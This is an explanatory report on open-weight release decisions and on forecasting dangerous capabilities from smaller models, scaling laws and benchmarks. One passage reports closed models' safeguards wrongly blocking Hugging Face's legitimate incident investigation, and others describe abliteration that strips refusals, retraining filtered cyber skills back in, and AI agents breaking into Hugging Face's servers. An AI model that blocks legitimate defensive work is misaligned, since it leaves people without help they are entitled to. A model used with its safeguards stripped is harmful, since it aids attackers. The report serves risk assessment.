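# Deciding whether to publish AI model weights when dangerous capabilities can only be estimated

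## What publishing model weights means and why the evidence is indirect

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants consist mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which determine how a model turns a prompt into an answer. A developer publishes the weights by posting them on a public site, where anyone can download them, alter them and run the model on their own machines. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China publish the weights of their flagship models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta publish the weights of some models, and Anthropic does not publish those of its Claude models.

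Deciding whether to publish a model's weights becomes hard when the model might have a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could materially help someone cause severe harm, chiefly through biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The developer would like to know how much of that ability the model has before publishing the weights. Usually it can only estimate this from smaller or earlier models, from a limited set of tests, or from tests run before anyone else has modified the model. Extrapolation means estimating a model's abilities beyond the tested range. Errors in extrapolation are more serious than usual here because nobody can recall published weights.

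### Open weights and hosted services

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. People often call such models "open source", but most developers withhold the training data and training code. For example, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 with a 47-page technical report and a custom license, but without the complete training data.

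The alternative to publishing weights is a hosted service. Users type into a website or send requests through a programming interface (an API), and the developer runs the model on its own computers and sends back only the answer. Because every request goes through the developer's system, the developer can screen prompts and answers, keep records, limit how much anyone uses the model, and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic closed accounts in 2026 after it found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic then used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful use, such as filters, monitoring or training a model to refuse.

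Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted service on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. During those eleven days, the company could have banned an abusive user or tightened a filter for everyone at once. Afterwards it could do so only for customers who stayed on its own service. Moonshot cannot monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy. If it fixes a flaw in the model, the fix reaches a downloaded copy only if the person running that copy installs it. The license still applies, but Tse and colleagues note that use restrictions do not reliably survive when people modify a model and upload the result again.

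Customers can override the guardrails on some hosted models too, because some services let them train a model further on their own examples. But the operator can fix this vulnerability after discovering it.

Publishing model weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who waits can still publish later. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that taking down the download page slows a model's spread, and a safer replacement may make it obsolete sooner, but neither removes existing copies. *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count* (Mo and Wu, 2026) cites a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion cumulative downloads of Chinese open-weight models. Downloads are a poor guide to how many people run the models, but the figure gives some idea of how hopeless a recall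 would be.

### The benefits of openness

Publishing weights poses a dilemma because open weights are useful to more people than attackers. The most obvious benefit is to researchers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes, often requires the parameters, which an API does not supply. Outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, look for biases and bugs, and attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use. Laboratories with small budgets can build on a system they could not afford to train.

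With published weights, companies and public bodies can run a model on their own servers without sending confidential records to anyone, and they can tune it to their own work. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports that Ramp and EY are adapting Nvidia's open models to financial documents. Being able to tune a model and run it locally also helps speakers of languages that the large developers neglect, and people without a dependable internet connection.

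Open-weight models also help defenders against cyber attacks. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use advanced closed models to work out what the intruders had done. According to CBS News, the safeguards on those models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

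The remaining argument for publishing weights is competition. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how a younger, poorer company such as Moonshot can extend its influence by releasing a strong model, even if it lacks the hardware to serve every user itself. Other firms then host the model.

The industry disagrees about how far these benefits offset the risks. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They acknowledged the risks but argued that openness lets more people find and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied days later that open weights seemed to him at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A developer can't decide whether to publish a particular model from general arguments like these. A model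 far weaker than those people can already download adds little danger (its marginal risk is low), but one with a new and serious capability may add a lot, so the developer still has to find out what its own model can do.

### How developers build and measure a model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First they adjust its parameters on an enormous body of text until it predicts well how a passage continues. The result, called the base model, contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In the second stage, called post-training, developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. After post-training, the model can follow instructions, write working software and decline certain requests. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in both stages, counted in FLOP,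 and is a rough measure of how much effort went into a model.

Developers and outside testers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark relevant to cyber attack, contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Its score reflects how far a model gets toward exploiting each one.

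A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government treats a model differently, for instance by refusing to publish it. Without a threshold, a test score doesn't settle whether to publish. Moonshot set an informal threshold for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To apply even that loose rule, Moonshot has to know how its model's cyber capability compares with the frontier, and the evidence for that is indirect.

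### Three gaps in the evidence

Developers can try to estimate what a new model will be able to do from smaller or earlier models, but size is a poor guide. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at any moment, as reported in The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, which has about a third as many parameters (552 billion, at most 16 billion of them active), and reported that it beat V4-Pro on benchmarks. The company credits new methods in the first stage of training and more reinforcement learning afterwards. These are a developer's claims about its own product, though DeepSeek was confident enough in them to begin retiring the larger model. If they are right, ranking the two models by parameter count would have put them in the wrong order. *Risks and Benefits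 of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), had already warned that better designs and training techniques could let models with fewer than 10 billion parameters match older ones above that mark.

Earlier scores can also mislead. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on a test called CyScenarioBench. When every score is zero, a forecaster cannot tell from the scores how soon a model will succeed. Some months later, Irregular judged Kimi K3 substantially more reliable at long cyber operations than any open-weight model it had tested before.

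The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities while it was still only a hosted service and published a preliminary assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so it was easier to attack than a company whose staff notice intruders and shut them out. But the institutes also capped the number of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) at 100 million, and a patient attacker might use more. They concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks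 by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. This is a careful conclusion, but it doesn't establish how many such attacks would follow, who would attempt them, or how much they would harm the victims. NTIA made the more general point that measuring the risk a model adds would remain extremely difficult even with a perfect forecast of its performance.

Once a model's weights are published, others can modify it. The simplest modification removes its refusals. Practitioners call this "abliteration", and a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. One capable team can make one and upload it for people who lack the skill to make their own.

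Further training can also add abilities, which is harder to foresee. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from its training data. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own cyber benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these figures. Someone with the missing data and enough hardware could try to train the lost skill back in, and neither score would apply to the resulting model. For this reason, Tse and colleagues hold that developers should judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning. Examiners cannot find that out through ordinary testing, where they send prompts and read the answers. The UK AI Security Institute points out that auditors need full access to the weights to assess the risks of modification.

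### Why direct evidence is scarce

A developer could narrow all three gaps by testing the finished model thoroughly, in realistic conditions, after trying every modification an attacker might try. One obstacle is that some of the most important choices come before there is a finished model to test. Tse and colleagues describe filtering hazardous material out of training data as one of the most durable defenses available, since nobody can reactivate an ability the model never acquired. But a developer has to filter the data before training, and so has to guess whether the model would otherwise be dangerous enough to justify filtering. Release dates can also limit the time for testing. When Moonshot launched the hosted version of K3, it promised the weights by July 27, which left outside testers less than two weeks. They ran only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted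 the model, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability rested on ExploitBench alone, which widened the range of error.

The most direct way to learn whether a model helps people make a dangerous pathogen would be to have two groups attempt it, one with the model and one with only the tools they already had, and compare their results. The difference is called uplift. Nobody can responsibly run that experiment with a dangerous pathogen, so researchers have to substitute harmless laboratory tasks or written questions. Laboratory work is slow even when the organism is safe.

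Cost is also an obstacle, mainly because modifying a large model is expensive. Ordinary benchmarks are fairly cheap to run. Artificial Analysis (2026) needed about 132 million output tokens to run Kimi K3 through its standard suite of nine evaluations. That output comes to about $2,000 at Moonshot's list price of $15 per million tokens, reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. K3's weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes and require a server with many specialized processors, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Retraining a model takes considerably more hardware than running it. A developer that wants to know what others could turn its largest model into must pay for that retraining and then test each altered version. Experimenting on a small model and extrapolating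 is much cheaper.

The open-weight models developers now have to judge are strong. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot published that model's weights in early November 2026. Three weeks earlier, Meta had launched Muse Spark Open, which Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). By Moonshot's account, the earlier Kimi K3 beat closed models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch but trailed the best closed models overall, and it scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

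## Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller models

Before a developer commits to a large training run, it can train a series of much smaller models in the same way, measure how they improve as training compute grows, and extend the trend. Researchers call the series a ladder and the formula they fit to it a scaling law. Most of these forecasts first estimate how well the large model will predict text, then convert that estimate into a test score. The first step helps because small models get steadily better at predicting text long before they can solve any problems on a hard test.

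### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average penalty for giving the actual next token too little probability, where the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that always gave it 100% would have a loss of zero.

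To build the ladder, developers pick several compute budgets and train models of different sizes at each one, since the same budget can pay for a large model that reads little text or a small model that reads a lot. They take the lowest loss at each budget and fit a curve through those points:

L(C) = L0 + A·C^(-a)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP and L(C) is the loss a model reaches with that compute. L0 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A sets the size of the reducible loss, which is the part that more compute can remove, and the exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks. If a were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would remove about 11% of the remaining reducible loss. A more detailed version, often called the Chinchilla law, has separate terms for the number of parameters and the amount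 of training text.

L0 is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because small models' losses are still far above it and give little information about where the curve flattens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law several times to separate samples of runs, using models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, where the estimates of L0 dominated. The same problem affected a comparison between two ways of arranging a model's layers. One design eventually won at large scale if the researchers fitted a separate L0 for each, but the other stayed ahead if the two shared an L0.

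*Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* notes that a fit without L0 predicts too low a loss at very large amounts of compute, so the large model looks better than it will be.

Forecasting errors can also come from how developers train the small models. They have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Lourie and colleagues found that this choice mattered more than anything else in the procedure. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw one, but it extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are more sensitive to these settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning will therefore make the small models look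 worse than they should and tilt the line fitted to their results. Careful tuning takes little compute at this size, since one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Will Held and other members of Marin, an open project that publishes its training experiments, made the most impressive recent forecast of loss. Their Delphi suite contains 88 training runs. According to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), which studies how different scaling laws can fit the same runs about equally well, 81 of these runs used seven compute budgets of up to about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The other seven are larger, and forecasters hold them back to check their predictions. The largest used 10^23 FLOP to train a 25-billion-parameter model on about 600 billion tokens. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of this model's final loss, though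 the model used roughly 300 times the compute of the largest models in the fit.

This result is remarkable, but it comes from one run of one carefully designed recipe. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasting methods on all seven of the larger runs. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.0182 nats on average, or about a 2% error in the typical probability of the right token. A Chinchilla law fitted to the same small runs missed by 0.149 nats, or about 16%. The choice of formula and fitting procedure therefore changed the error eightfold. The best method, which corrected the Chinchilla fit with a machine-learning model, missed by 0.005 nats at 10^21 FLOP and 0.032 at 10^23. Its designers worked after the runs had finished, and its error still grew sixfold between those two scales.

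### From loss to a test score

A developer worried about cyber attacks doesn't much care about nats. The second step turns the predicted loss into a test score with an S-shaped curve:

S(L) = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

S is the share of the test that the model gets right, and L is its loss. The constant g is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question and close to zero when the model has to write out a number or a program. The midpoint m is the loss at which the score is halfway between g and 100%, and k sets how steeply the score rises around that point. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses a curve of this shape, with a weighted version of the loss in place of L. To forecast a large model's score, the developer puts the model's planned compute into the first formula and the resulting loss into the second.

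Small errors in forecast loss can cause large errors in predicted score where the curve is steep. Suppose that k is 10 (an invented value) and that the true loss is at the midpoint of the curve for a test where guessing scores 0%, so the true score is 50%. If the forecast loss is too low by the Delphi team's average error of 0.0182 nats, the predicted score is 55%. If it is too low by 0.149 nats, the predicted score is 82%. Where the curve is nearly flat, the same errors would barely change the predicted score.

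General loss also predicts any one skill only roughly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore first predict a model's loss on each task from its number of parameters and amount of training text, then use that task loss to predict its score. Task loss measures how much probability the model gives to the task's correct answers, so it can improve while the model still gets every question wrong.

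But if all the small models score at chance, the developer has no rising scores from which to estimate k and m. Marin faced this problem with Delphi, whose models stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP on the tests it wanted to forecast. The team took the second curve from models that other developers had trained. This works only if the Delphi models turn probability into correct answers at the same rate as those models, and we cannot tell from the 0.2% error in loss whether they do.

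Compute can stop predicting ability when the training data changes. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models with the same design and text sources but different proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other material. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and BBH, a set of reasoning problems. Lourie and colleagues accept loss as a stand-in for ability only while the training data stays fixed.

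If a developer filters its training data for safety, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a ladder of smaller models trained on unfiltered text would be a poor guide to the filtered model's cyber score. The developer would have to train a second ladder on the filtered data, and even that forecast would miss abilities that the large model gains in post-training.

OpenAI gave the best-known early demonstration of score forecasting with GPT-4 in 2023. Before the model finished training, OpenAI predicted how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The prediction was close, but it covered only problems that every one of those smaller models had solved at least once in many attempts. A safety team would worry more about the excluded problems, because a new dangerous ability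 is by definition one the smaller models lacked.

### How far score forecasts miss

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured the accuracy of the two-step method across 30 tests. They fitted it to models of up to about a billion parameters, then predicted the results of OLMo 2 13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They made each prediction twice, using the test's usual score and then bits per byte, a form of task loss that divides the penalty on the correct answer by its length. The errors below are percentages of the true value, so a 10% error on a true score of 50% means a prediction that is off by five percentage points.

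| Test | What it contains | Error in the usual score | Error in bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Minerva MATH | Competition mathematics | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP | Basic programming problems | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic in words | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 7.6% | 27.8% |

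The usual scores were hardest to predict on tests such as GSM8K and MBPP, where the model has to work out an answer and write it down. These tests are also the most like the tasks that matter for misuse, where an attacker needs a working program and has no list of options to choose from. Bits per byte was easier to predict on 73% of the tests, but a safety team that knows a future model's bits per byte still has to work out how often the model will succeed.

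Some of the forecast error comes from noise in the test scores. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and scores vary from one checkpoint to the next. Heineman and colleagues found that scores from the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model spanned a range of 1.7 percentage points on one science test. Tests whose scores varied more in the 13-billion-parameter model also had larger forecast errors. Averaging the results of several late checkpoints of the small models reduced the error in bits per byte on 20 of the 30 tests. A better curve can't remove noise in the large model's own score, so a forecast whose error is smaller than the variation between that model's checkpoints is partly lucky.

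None of this helps much when every small model scores near zero, which was the situation on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, propose making the test easier by measured amounts. They start with a worked solution to each problem and show the model part of it, either by cutting the solution off partway through or by hiding a random share of the words. They can then vary the hint from nothing to the whole solution. A third method, called logit mixing, has a stronger model influence each token that the weaker one chooses. At the heart of the forecast is one expression for both compute and hints:

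σ(β1·log10(C) + β2·H + β3), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))

C is again training compute, and H is the size of the hint. The fitted numbers β1 and β2 set how much compute and hints raise the score, and β3 sets the starting level. The full formula has three more numbers, which let the curve start flat, then rise, and level off before 100%. Because larger hints and extra compute move a model along the same curve, the researchers can learn the curve's shape from small models with hints. They then set H to zero to predict the large model's score on the original test.

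They tried this on the Delphi ladder and on four families of released models, three from Qwen and one from Gemma. Across these families, the median error in the forecast for the largest model was 4.3 percentage points with hints and 21 without. In one case, an ordinary S-curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which had scored near zero, predicted that a model with 32 billion parameters would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition. It actually scored 12%. A forecast from the same two small models with hints was within three percentage points of that score.

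On Delphi, the researchers used models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the GSM8K score of the 10^23 FLOP model, which was 25.9%. Logit mixing came within three points, while the ordinary curve predicted a score 13 points too low. The logit mixing forecast needed several copies of the small models, each trained from a different random starting point. Over a range of forecasts, the average error was 3.3 points with the extra copies and 10.2 points with only the original copy at each budget. A developer that trains each rung of its ladder once, as most would to save money, should expect an error closer to 10.2 points. Half the forecasts had errors larger than the median of 4.3 points. Delphi was also the only ladder designed for forecasting.

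### Forecasting from models that already exist

A developer can avoid training a ladder of smaller models by using models that others have released. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) describes how Ruan and colleagues did this in 2024 using what they called observational scaling laws. They collected many public models' scores on many benchmarks and used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to compress each model's scores into a few numbers. These numbers are estimates of broad abilities such as reasoning or programming.

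Each broad ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute within a family of models trained the same way. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. To forecast a new model's score on a test, the developer estimates its family's efficiency from smaller members, extends the line to the new model's compute, and uses an S-curve to convert the predicted abilities into a predicted score. This method takes little compute and draws on a much wider variety of models than one company's series of smaller models.

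Kearns objects that the main number this procedure produces mostly reflects a model's size, and that the other numbers fit the particular benchmarks in the collection too closely. In his Oxford master's thesis, he fitted a different statistical model to results from a public leaderboard. That model separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, and it predicted scores on tests left out of the fit more accurately. His objection is serious for dangerous capabilities, because a forecaster who has compressed scores on common sense and arithmetic into three numbers has no guarantee that skill at virology correlates with any of them.

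Other forecasters start from models' release dates. In early 2025, one group tried six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, checking each method against results it had not used. The group chose to predict a model's rating from its release date, and then its benchmark scores from the rating. The ratings were based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The group forecast that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and that agents not tuned for the task would solve 54%.

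In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was about six points too high. But the benchmark's maintainers measured about 74% for the same model with a very simple agent, about 20 points above the forecast for untuned agents. The second error is more worrying for a developer deciding whether to publish weights, because it means people with little skill could get more out of a model than the forecast implied.

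A forecaster can use a general capability index instead of the rating. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines dozens of benchmarks into such an index. The forecaster can extend the index's trend over time and then relate the index to scores on a particular test. This works best for predicting what the strongest model anywhere will be able to do by some date, and is less useful for predicting what one company's next release will do. For example, nobody could have predicted from Kimi K3's release date that it would score less than half as much on ExploitBench as the leading American models.

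### Which of these tests measure danger

Nearly all the forecasting errors measured so far come from tests of general abilities. MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and the competition mathematics problems test factual knowledge, reasoning and coding. Someone planning an attack might need those skills, but a high score on any of these tests does not indicate that the model could help the attack succeed. The same is true of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which van Adrichem and colleagues also forecast scores. SWE-bench Verified measures software repair, which overlaps with finding vulnerabilities but is mostly legitimate work.

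Cybench and ExploitBench come much closer to a dangerous capability, since both test skills that people use to break into computer systems. Epoch AI includes both in its index, but they are only two of dozens of entries and have little influence on the total. The group that forecast SWE-bench Verified also forecast Cybench. The studies of Delphi, OLMo and hinted tests did not measure forecast errors on biological or chemical weapons tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they did not try hints on any safety evaluations.

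Forecasting errors measured on other tasks may not carry over to dangerous capabilities. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale, and scores on some of the others jumped suddenly or fell as models grew. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also expensive, so developers run them fewer times and get noisier scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000 at current prices. They suggest replaying part of a successful attack and letting the model finish it, which would give small models a chance to score, but someone has to produce a successful attack first. For a pathogen, a detailed worked solution would itself be hazardous, so a developer would need a good reason to write one.

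### A worked example

A simple example with invented numbers shows how much these errors matter to a release decision. Suppose a developer has trained three models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, which solve 5%, 9% and 16% of a cyber test. It plans a model with 10^26 FLOP and has decided not to publish the weights of any model that scores 50% or more. Because its smaller models already succeed occasionally, the developer might fit a line directly to their test scores, without using the loss.

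A straight line through the raw percentages would eventually pass 100%, so forecasters usually convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The three scores become about −2.94, −2.31 and −1.66. A straight line through these points rises by about 0.64 for every tenfold increase in compute, so the odds of success nearly double each time. The line passes through −2.31 at 10^23 FLOP. The planned model is three tenfold steps beyond that, so its predicted log-odds are −2.31 + 3 × 0.64, or about −0.38, which converts to a score of 41%.

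A forecast of 41% would allow the developer to publish. The three points fit the line almost perfectly, but any two points define a line, so only the third tests the fit. If the slope could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction, with the line held fixed at its middle point, the forecast ranges from 27% to 56%, and the developer can't rule out that the model will cross the threshold.

An uncertainty of 0.2 is not especially pessimistic. If each model attempts each separate task once and either passes or fails, the test would need about 180 tasks to bring the standard error of the slope down to 0.2, counting only chance in the individual results. Even then, the true slope would differ from the estimate by more than 0.2 about one time in three. Allowing for an error of 0.4, which covers about 95% of cases, widens the forecast to between 17% and 70%. ExploitBench has only 41 vulnerabilities, though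 partial credit yields somewhat more information from each.

The developer might also ask how much compute it would take to reach the threshold, so that it knows when to begin filtering data or arranging outside tests. The central line reaches 50% at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. With the steeper slope, it does so at about 5 × 10^25, which is half the compute of the planned model. With the shallower slope, it takes about 1.6 × 10^28, roughly 300 times as much as with the steeper one. All three estimates depend on the line staying straight well beyond the largest model the developer has tested, over a 50-fold increase in compute for the lowest estimate and a 16,000-fold increase for the highest.

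## Why forecasts miss dangerous capabilities

Forecasts from small models are least reliable when those models fail a test completely, which is also when a safety team most needs a warning. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models acquire some abilities suddenly or only seem to because of the way tests are scored. Post-training has since made forecasting harder, because it can greatly improve a model without changing its size or retraining its base model.

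### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as training compute grew, then rose sharply. GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until the 13-billion-parameter version, which took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP for similar arithmetic. On the MMLU exam questions, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

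Experts can easily misread test scores that stay flat as models grow. The largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault and suggested trying another. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it scored better than chance.

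For a release decision, small models' failure at a task is weak evidence that a large model will fail too. The amount of compute at which an ability first appeared isn't a safe limit for later models either. Wei and colleagues note that better training data could give a smaller model the same ability.

### Whether the scoring creates the jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many sudden jumps in models' measured abilities come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises steadily as the model grows. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, scores will stay near zero for a long time, then climb steeply.

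"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that sudden jumps in ability can come from the way answers are scored. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many corrections each one needed, the sudden jump became a steady improvement. They also wrote more test problems and found that even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring. The earlier tests had been too short to detect this, since a test with 100 questions can't measure a success rate of 0.1%. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the model ranked the correct option first. The researchers could also make image models seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

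"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" does not claim that language models never gain abilities suddenly. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scores jump because tests give no partial credit, and called this "at best an incomplete explanation". On six BIG-Bench tasks, they saw loss improve while the scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

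A later review of research on how models work internally, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), for example, performance on two sets of exam questions still turned upward at a particular loss when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, changing only the random seed between runs. The results fell into two clusters even under a continuous measure, so a developer that trains one small model may get an unlucky run and conclude that the ability is absent.

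If a jump in a model's measured ability comes from all-or-nothing scoring, a developer can get some warning by measuring partial progress. The jump may still matter in practice, because an exploit that is 90% correct usually doesn't run. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that, for AI abilities in general, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and it isn't clear that anyone can predict it from measures of partial progress. It adds that researchers may be finding those measures only after they have seen the jump.

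Scores that count only complete attacks can understate danger. A model that never completes an attack alone may still save a skilled attacker weeks of work, because that person can finish an exploit the model got most of the way through. The rate of complete success matters much more for an unskilled attacker.

### Why scores stay erratic when loss is smooth

Some of the same researchers later asked why test scores remain hard to predict even when loss falls smoothly. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a tester turns a model's probabilities into a score, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

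To score a multiple-choice question, the tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. This probability follows compute closely. The tester then discards everything except the listed options, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong answers, but gets it wrong if it puts the whole 60% on one of them.

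On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model gave the correct answer correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. Restricting the probabilities to the listed options reduced that share to 40%, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The Brier score, a smoother measure that penalizes a model according to how far its probabilities are from the truth, didn't restore it. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a shift in probability from one wrong answer to another can change the result on one question without an opposite change on other questions to cancel it.

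This finding is a serious problem for forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests of virology or chemistry. Even a perfect forecast of how much probability a model will give to the right answers leaves its score uncertain. A better forecast would also have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question, and those probabilities can differ by several orders of magnitude between models that give the correct answer the same probability. The study doesn't cover tasks where a model has to write a working exploit, which have no fixed list of wrong answers.

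### A ten-step attack

Cyber attacks usually involve many steps, and small improvements at each one can greatly raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has ten independent steps that must all work, and a model succeeds at each with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p^10. Raising the model's success rate per step from 80% to 93% therefore raises its success rate for the whole attack from about 11% to about 48%.

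A test of single steps would show an improvement of 13 percentage points, while a count of finished attacks would show the success rate more than quadrupling. If the model succeeded only half the time at each of the ten steps, it would finish about one attack in 1,000, and a test of 100 attempts would probably record none. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) also multiplied success rates this way for strings of digits, though they acknowledged that success on one digit isn't strictly independent of success on the others.

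Real attacks break the assumption. Some targets are easier than others, so a model that succeeds at one step is more likely to succeed at the next. The model may also notice a mistake and try again, unless the mistake has alerted someone who shuts it out. The following table uses invented numbers to show how much these differences matter. In the second row, half the targets are easy and half are hard. In one case, the model succeeds at 97% of steps on easy targets and 63% on hard ones, for an average of 80%. In the other, it succeeds at 99% and 87%, for an average of 93%.

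| How the ten steps behave | Attacks finished at 80% per step | Attacks finished at 93% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with one try at each step | 11% | 48% |
| Half the targets easy, half hard | 37% | 58% |
| All steps succeed or fail together | 80% | 93% |
| One retry per step, and no failure ends the attack | 66% | 95% |
| One retry per step, but half of first failures end the attack | 28% | 68% |

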